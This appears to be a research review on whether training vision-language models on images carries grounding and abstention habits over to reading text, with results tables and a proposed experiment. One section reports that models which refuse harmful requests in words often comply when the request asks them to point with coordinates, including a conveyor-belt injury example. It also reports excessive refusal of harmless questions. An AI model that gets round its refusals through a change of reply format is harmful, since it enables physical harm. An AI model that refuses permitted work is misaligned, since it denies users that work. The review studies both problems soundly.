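| Vicuna | Full | 47.0% | 35.8% | 72.3% |

With LoRA, LLaMA2 gained 7.1 points and then scored higher than LLaMA2-chat, which its developers had trained on more than a million human annotations. Vicuna, however, lost 11.2 points.

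The LLaMA2 model with the largest gain on TruthfulQA was no better than chance on POPE, assuming the scores are accuracies, and Vicuna had the largest loss on TruthfulQA and the best POPE score. If the gains came from learning to check answers against pictures, the models that gained most should also have done well on POPE. Six results from different starting models can't establish a trade-off, but they don't suggest that the two scores reflect the same skill.

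Vicuna is LLaMA trained on 125,000 conversations, and a simpler explanation for its loss is that the new training seems to have erased what it had gained from them. After full fine-tuning, Vicuna and LLaMA both scored 35.8%, and they were within 0.2 points of each other on two other versions of TruthfulQA. The same data could help a model with no earlier instruction training simply because it contains instructions.

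Tu and colleagues also repeated the training with the same questions and answers but no pictures. The text alone produced most of the gain, and the pictures added about 2.5 points on average. They credit the quality of the instructions, and argue that the text is good partly because it describes real images. But training without pictures teaches a model to describe images it hasn't been given, with replies such as "The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV)." If that training raises a TruthfulQA score nearly as much as training with pictures does, a higher score is poor evidence that a model answers only from what it has been given.

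TruthfulQA can't measure whether a model answers only from the evidence given, because its questions come without a passage or picture and the model has to answer from what it learned in training. A model could know that cracking knuckles doesn't cause arthritis and still say that two lidded cups contain tea when a note mentions only the cups and a kettle.

More recent results also show little effect on text. Lee and Hwang trained LLaVA-1.5 on the examples and words that depend most on the image, which reduced its hallucinations about images but left its truthfulness in text almost unchanged. Its TruthfulQA score went from 45.86% to 46.01%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 51.68% to 51.35%. They present these results as reassurance that the training does not harm text ability. They had kept about 40,000 text-only examples in the training data unchanged, which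 probably helped to hold the scores steady.

### Reading a passage after visual instruction tuning

Two of the other tests that Tu and colleagues used, SQuAD and BoolQ, do give the model evidence to answer from. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about passages. SQuAD's F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Starting model | Training | BoolQ accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
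|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Full | 75.1% → 47.5% | 19.5% → 9.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | Full | 78.1% → 52.5% | 19.3% → 10.1% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | Full | 65.6% → 53.6% | 20.7% → 8.6% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | LoRA | 65.6% → 66.3% | 20.7% → 18.8% |
| OpenAlpaca 3B | Full | 71.1% → 69.0% | 28.2% → 12.1% |
| OpenAlpaca 3B | LoRA | 71.1% → 71.1% | 28.2% → 24.2% |

After full fine-tuning, three of the four models did about as well on BoolQ as random guessing. With LoRA, BoolQ scores hardly changed and SQuAD scores fell by 2 to 4 points. Learning to answer from pictures did not make these models clearly better at answering from passages under either method.

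The size of the losses is harder to interpret. LLaMA's MMLU score also fell by nine points and its arithmetic score fell from 8.0% to 0.9%, so some of its loss on BoolQ may reflect general damage. Vicuna's case is clearer, because it lost only 3.2 points on MMLU but 25.6 on BoolQ. The SQuAD scores probably exaggerate the problem, because models trained on LLaVA's data learn to answer in full sentences, which get a low F1 even when they contain the right words. That may also be why the scores were so low to begin with. Part of the drop on BoolQ could come from a new bias towards either "yes" or "no".

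Text-only training can have a similar effect. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* reports that language models become worse at using text in the prompt after ordinary instruction tuning, and traces this to training examples whose answers barely depend on what the user supplied. Identifying the examples that do depend on the supplied text, and marking them with an indicator during training, largely preserved the ability. LLaVA's data may cause the same problem in another way. Its answers depend on a picture and a short question, never on a passage, so the model gets no practice at reading one. Tu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

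A different experiment by Lee and Hwang shows how training on pictures can affect a model's use of text. They gave LLaVA-1.5 a photo, a question and a description containing a false statement that pointed to the wrong answer. The original model got 32.1% of these questions right, and the model trained on image-dependent examples got 42.3%. Without the false text, both got about 78%. The training evidently made the model less likely to follow text that contradicted a photo. That helped here because the text was always the false source, but the experiment didn't test whether the model would also disregard a true description of a photo too blurred to read. The model may have learned to rely more on photos without learning to judge which source supports the answer.

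### From passages to pictures

The best evidence that a habit can carry over between text and images comes from training that began with text. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), which Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) later published as *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, introduced a method called CINGS. It differs from ordinary instruction tuning only by placing a relevant passage just before each answer in the training data.

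In one example, the instruction is "Generate a fact about recycling" and the answer is that Europe recycled 3.67 million tonnes of plastic waste in 2018. In ordinary training, nothing in the input contains that figure, so the model can only learn to produce it from memory. With CINGS, the model first receives a passage that includes the figure. The two losses for an instruction i and a response made of tokens r_k are

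$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} = -\sum_k \log p(r_k \mid i, r_{<k}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CINGS}} = -\sum_k \log p(r_k \mid i, c, r_{<k})$$

where c is the passage. The passage's own tokens don't count towards the loss, so the model gains nothing from memorising them. Suppose that a model without the passage gives the figure a probability of 1 in 1,000. Its loss on the figure is then about 10 bits, and training will push it to store the fact. If a model with the passage can copy the figure with a probability of 0.9, its loss is only 0.15 bits, and there is little left to store.

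The researchers trained three language models this way on 29,000 examples, and three others on the same examples without the passages. On 11 sets of questions that came with text, CINGS raised the average score by 5.5 points. The gain was larger on a set that tests whether a model uses the supplied text when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Llama 2's accuracy on that set rose from 54.1% to 75.1%.

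They then turned all six into vision-language models with the same LLaVA training. The models in each pair differed only in whether their earlier text training had included passages. The table compares them on POPE and on AMBER, another hallucination test, whose CHAIR score corresponds to CHAIR_i.

| Language model | AMBER CHAIR, ordinary → CINGS | Coverage | "Hal" score | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
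| Llama 2 7B | 9.3 → 7.3 | 47.8 → 48.0 | 38.8 → 30.5 | 84.7 → 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 → 8.6 | 53.8 → 54.6 | 39.8 → 47.2 | 87.3 → 87.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.5 → 7.2 | 49.1 → 52.9 | 34.4 → 40.2 | 87.9 → 88.8 |

Practice at using passages made the models name absent objects less often when they described pictures, even though the practice included no pictures. The effect persisted after three rounds of training on LLaVA's 158,000 instructions. Coverage stayed the same or rose, whereas most of the preference-trained models improved by mentioning less. In one description of a photo of an arcade machine, the ordinary model added two people who weren't there, while the CINGS model described the machine's buttons.

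The "Hal" column complicates the result. In AMBER, this score is normally the share of descriptions that contain any hallucination, so lower is better, but the paper's table marks higher as better. If the numbers are right and only the label is wrong, the share of faulty descriptions fell for Llama 2 and rose for the other two models. It could have risen because the CINGS models wrote longer descriptions, which gave them more chances to make an error even though a smaller share of what they wrote was wrong. The gains on POPE are also under one point.

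The researchers suggest two reasons for the improvement. The first is that, while writing an answer, CINGS models put more weight than ordinary models on the supplied passage and less on the words they have already written. The second is that CINGS models appear to have lost some of their stored knowledge, since without a passage they answered questions about as accurately as ordinary models or less accurately. The researchers propose using a CINGS model when a passage is available and an ordinary one when it is not.

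This habit of using evidence is only part of restraint. The researchers kept only training examples that had a relevant passage, so the training data had no examples where the passage lacked the answer. A CINGS model still answers when it has no passage, but with less knowledge to draw on. Its advantage also shrank as the researchers added more retrieved passages to the prompt, and they suspect that irrelevant passages misled it. A model that had learned to check whether a passage supports its answer should be harder to mislead.

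The main measures did not include abstention either. The text tests mostly checked whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the reply, so the results don't show how a CINGS model would respond when asked about the lidded cups.

The habit also depended on the content of the passages. Training a model on passages and answers that contradicted what it already knew gave an average text score of 53.6, compared with 59.2 for the original passages. Passages about invented facts gave only 49.1. These averages appear to be for Llama 2, which scored 52.9 after ordinary training. The contradictory passages might have been expected to teach reliance on the passage especially well, because memory is no help with them. The model apparently learned more from the original passages than a rule to follow the text it is given.

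### New questions about images

Training can carry over between image tasks too, though the evidence is mostly about whether answers are correct. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, by Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), used 540 images and four sets of questions about them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, with an existing question to start from for three sets and only the image for the fourth. Six open models got only 1% to 9% of the questions right without the images, so the questions do depend on what the images show.

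Singla and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on each set of questions, using 440 of the images and rewarding correct answers in the right format. Accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points on the other 100 images. On questions from benchmarks that had supplied none of the training images, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on the question set used in training.

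Singla and colleagues conclude that training can partly remove a model's reliance on language priors. The rise in accuracy is evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show what transferred. The most direct test of reliance on priors would be to see how the trained models answer without the images, but they ran a test of that kind only on other models. Learning to finish answers in the expected form could also have raised accuracy. They treat the new benchmarks as free of this problem because the reward did not target them, but a model that has learned the form would probably benefit on any test marked in the same way.

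The results across the four sets also don't fit their explanation well. If the models had mainly learned to look at the image, the questions written from the image alone should have produced the most transfer. Instead, harder rewrites of existing questions did. The tests are small and involve only one model, so the ranking could be partly due to chance.

None of this training rewarded restraint, because every question had an answer and a refusal received no credit for correctness. A model can therefore improve on such tests while losing caution that may have been justified. Lee and Hwang, for example, asked LLaVA-1.5 whether an airplane in a photo was taking off or landing. The original model said it couldn't tell for certain from the image and described what it could see. After training on image-dependent examples, it said the airplane was taking off. Lee and Hwang count this as an improvement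 because the new answer is accurate and agrees with those of stronger models. But a single photo of a plane low over a runway may not be enough to settle the question, in which case the new answer is no better supported than the old one.

Ahmed and colleagues found on MMStar that abstention can transfer between sets of image questions when training includes it. However, the task was much the same across the sets, with a question, an image and a reply in words.

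### Refusals in words and refusals in pointing

Some vision-language models can reply by pointing, giving the coordinates of a spot or a box in the image. A robot or a program that clicks on screens may act on those coordinates. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse them when asked to point. They wrote 15,401 harmful requests, each in two forms that differed only in the kind of reply they asked for.

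All five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused harmful requests less often when asked to point to something in an image than when asked a question. The average gap was 31 to 59 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. For example, one model refused to say which object to put on a fast conveyor belt so that it would roll off and injure someone nearby, but when asked for a box, it drew one around an object.

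Shayegani and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B with refusals in one form or both. The table shows how often it refused requests involving direct harm and requests involving physical danger. The training included no examples involving physical danger. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless questions from MOSSBench, a test of excessive caution.

| Refusals in the training data | Direct harm: question / pointing | Physical danger: question / pointing | Harmless questions refused |
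|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.0% / 9.7% | 45.7% / 4.9% | 15.3% |
| Questions only | 86.5% / 1.8% | 63.4% / 3.0% | 27.3% |
| Pointing only | 95.6% / 94.2% | 84.8% / 71.3% | 55.0% |
| Both | 92.9% / 96.5% | 79.9% / 68.9% | 24.7% |

Training the model to refuse when answering questions did not make it refuse more in pointing tasks, where it refused even less often than before. Training it to refuse in pointing tasks did make it refuse questions, but it also refused more than half of the harmless ones. The comparison is not quite even, since the first version learned from 20 refusals and the second from 100. Still, 20 were enough to make the model refuse more questions on two of the three sets of harmful requests.

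Pointing refusals probably fell for the same reason that mirages rose when Ahmed and colleagues trained only on correctly matched images. The data also contained ordinary pointing examples, which kept the model good at the task. Once the researchers removed the pointing refusals, every remaining pointing example ended in coordinates, so the model learned that a request to point always gets a location.

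One of the other models, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it points. On requests that relied on social stereotypes, its reasoning favored refusing 64.5% of the time, but it still pointed in over 99% of cases. As with unanswerable questions, a model can register a reason to decline without acting on it.

These experiments are about harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model holds back when a photo doesn't show the answer. A model refuses a harmful request because of what the user wants, and it should do so however clear the photo is. But the same gap could easily appear when the evidence is missing. A model that has learned to reply "the lids are on, so I can't tell" might still return a box if a user asked it to point to the cup with tea in it.

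### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train a model on image-anchored instructions, with and without examples of declining to answer, and then measure how often it declines when a document lacks the answer. A web search in early December 2026 found no study that does this.

*Dr. No* comes closest to testing whether the habit carries over from images to text, since it studies abstention with both. But its main experiments use a different model for each, and the internal features to adjust were chosen separately for each model. These experiments don't show whether a feature found with images would work on documents.

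Its text results show that abstention may not transfer far even within text. The researchers used unsolvable maths problems to find features linked to abstaining in Qwen3.5-2B. With these features strengthened, the model declined 88.2% of other unsolvable maths problems, up from 71.0%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell only from 71.3% to 69.2%. Strengthening the same features did not help on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions fell from 61.1% to 59.9%. The paper suggests that a flaw in a maths problem is already present in the prompt, whereas a gap in the passages may become apparent only once the model tries to combine them. Abstention learned from photos may therefore not help with passages either.

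The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same photos, questions and ordinary answers. They would also train the second copy on blank images, wrong images and questions like the one about the lidded cups, each with a reply that explains what is missing. Both copies would then answer questions about passages, half containing the answer and half on the right topic but without it.

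If the second copy declined more often only when the passage lacked the answer, restraint would have carried over from images to text. If it declined more often whether or not the passage contained the answer, it would have learned a general reluctance to answer. If the two copies behaved alike, the training would have taught something specific to images. The results from Tu and colleagues suggest using LoRA, so that the training doesn't damage reading in general, and testing the original model as well. Responses would also have to be marked by meaning, because a model that has practised saying "this image is blank" might correctly decline to answer from a passage but word its refusal oddly.

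A test of whether the habit carries over to text could start with Ahmed and colleagues' trained models. The matrices they trained to produce refusals are in the language model, which processes documents as well as images, so the refusals could in principle carry over.
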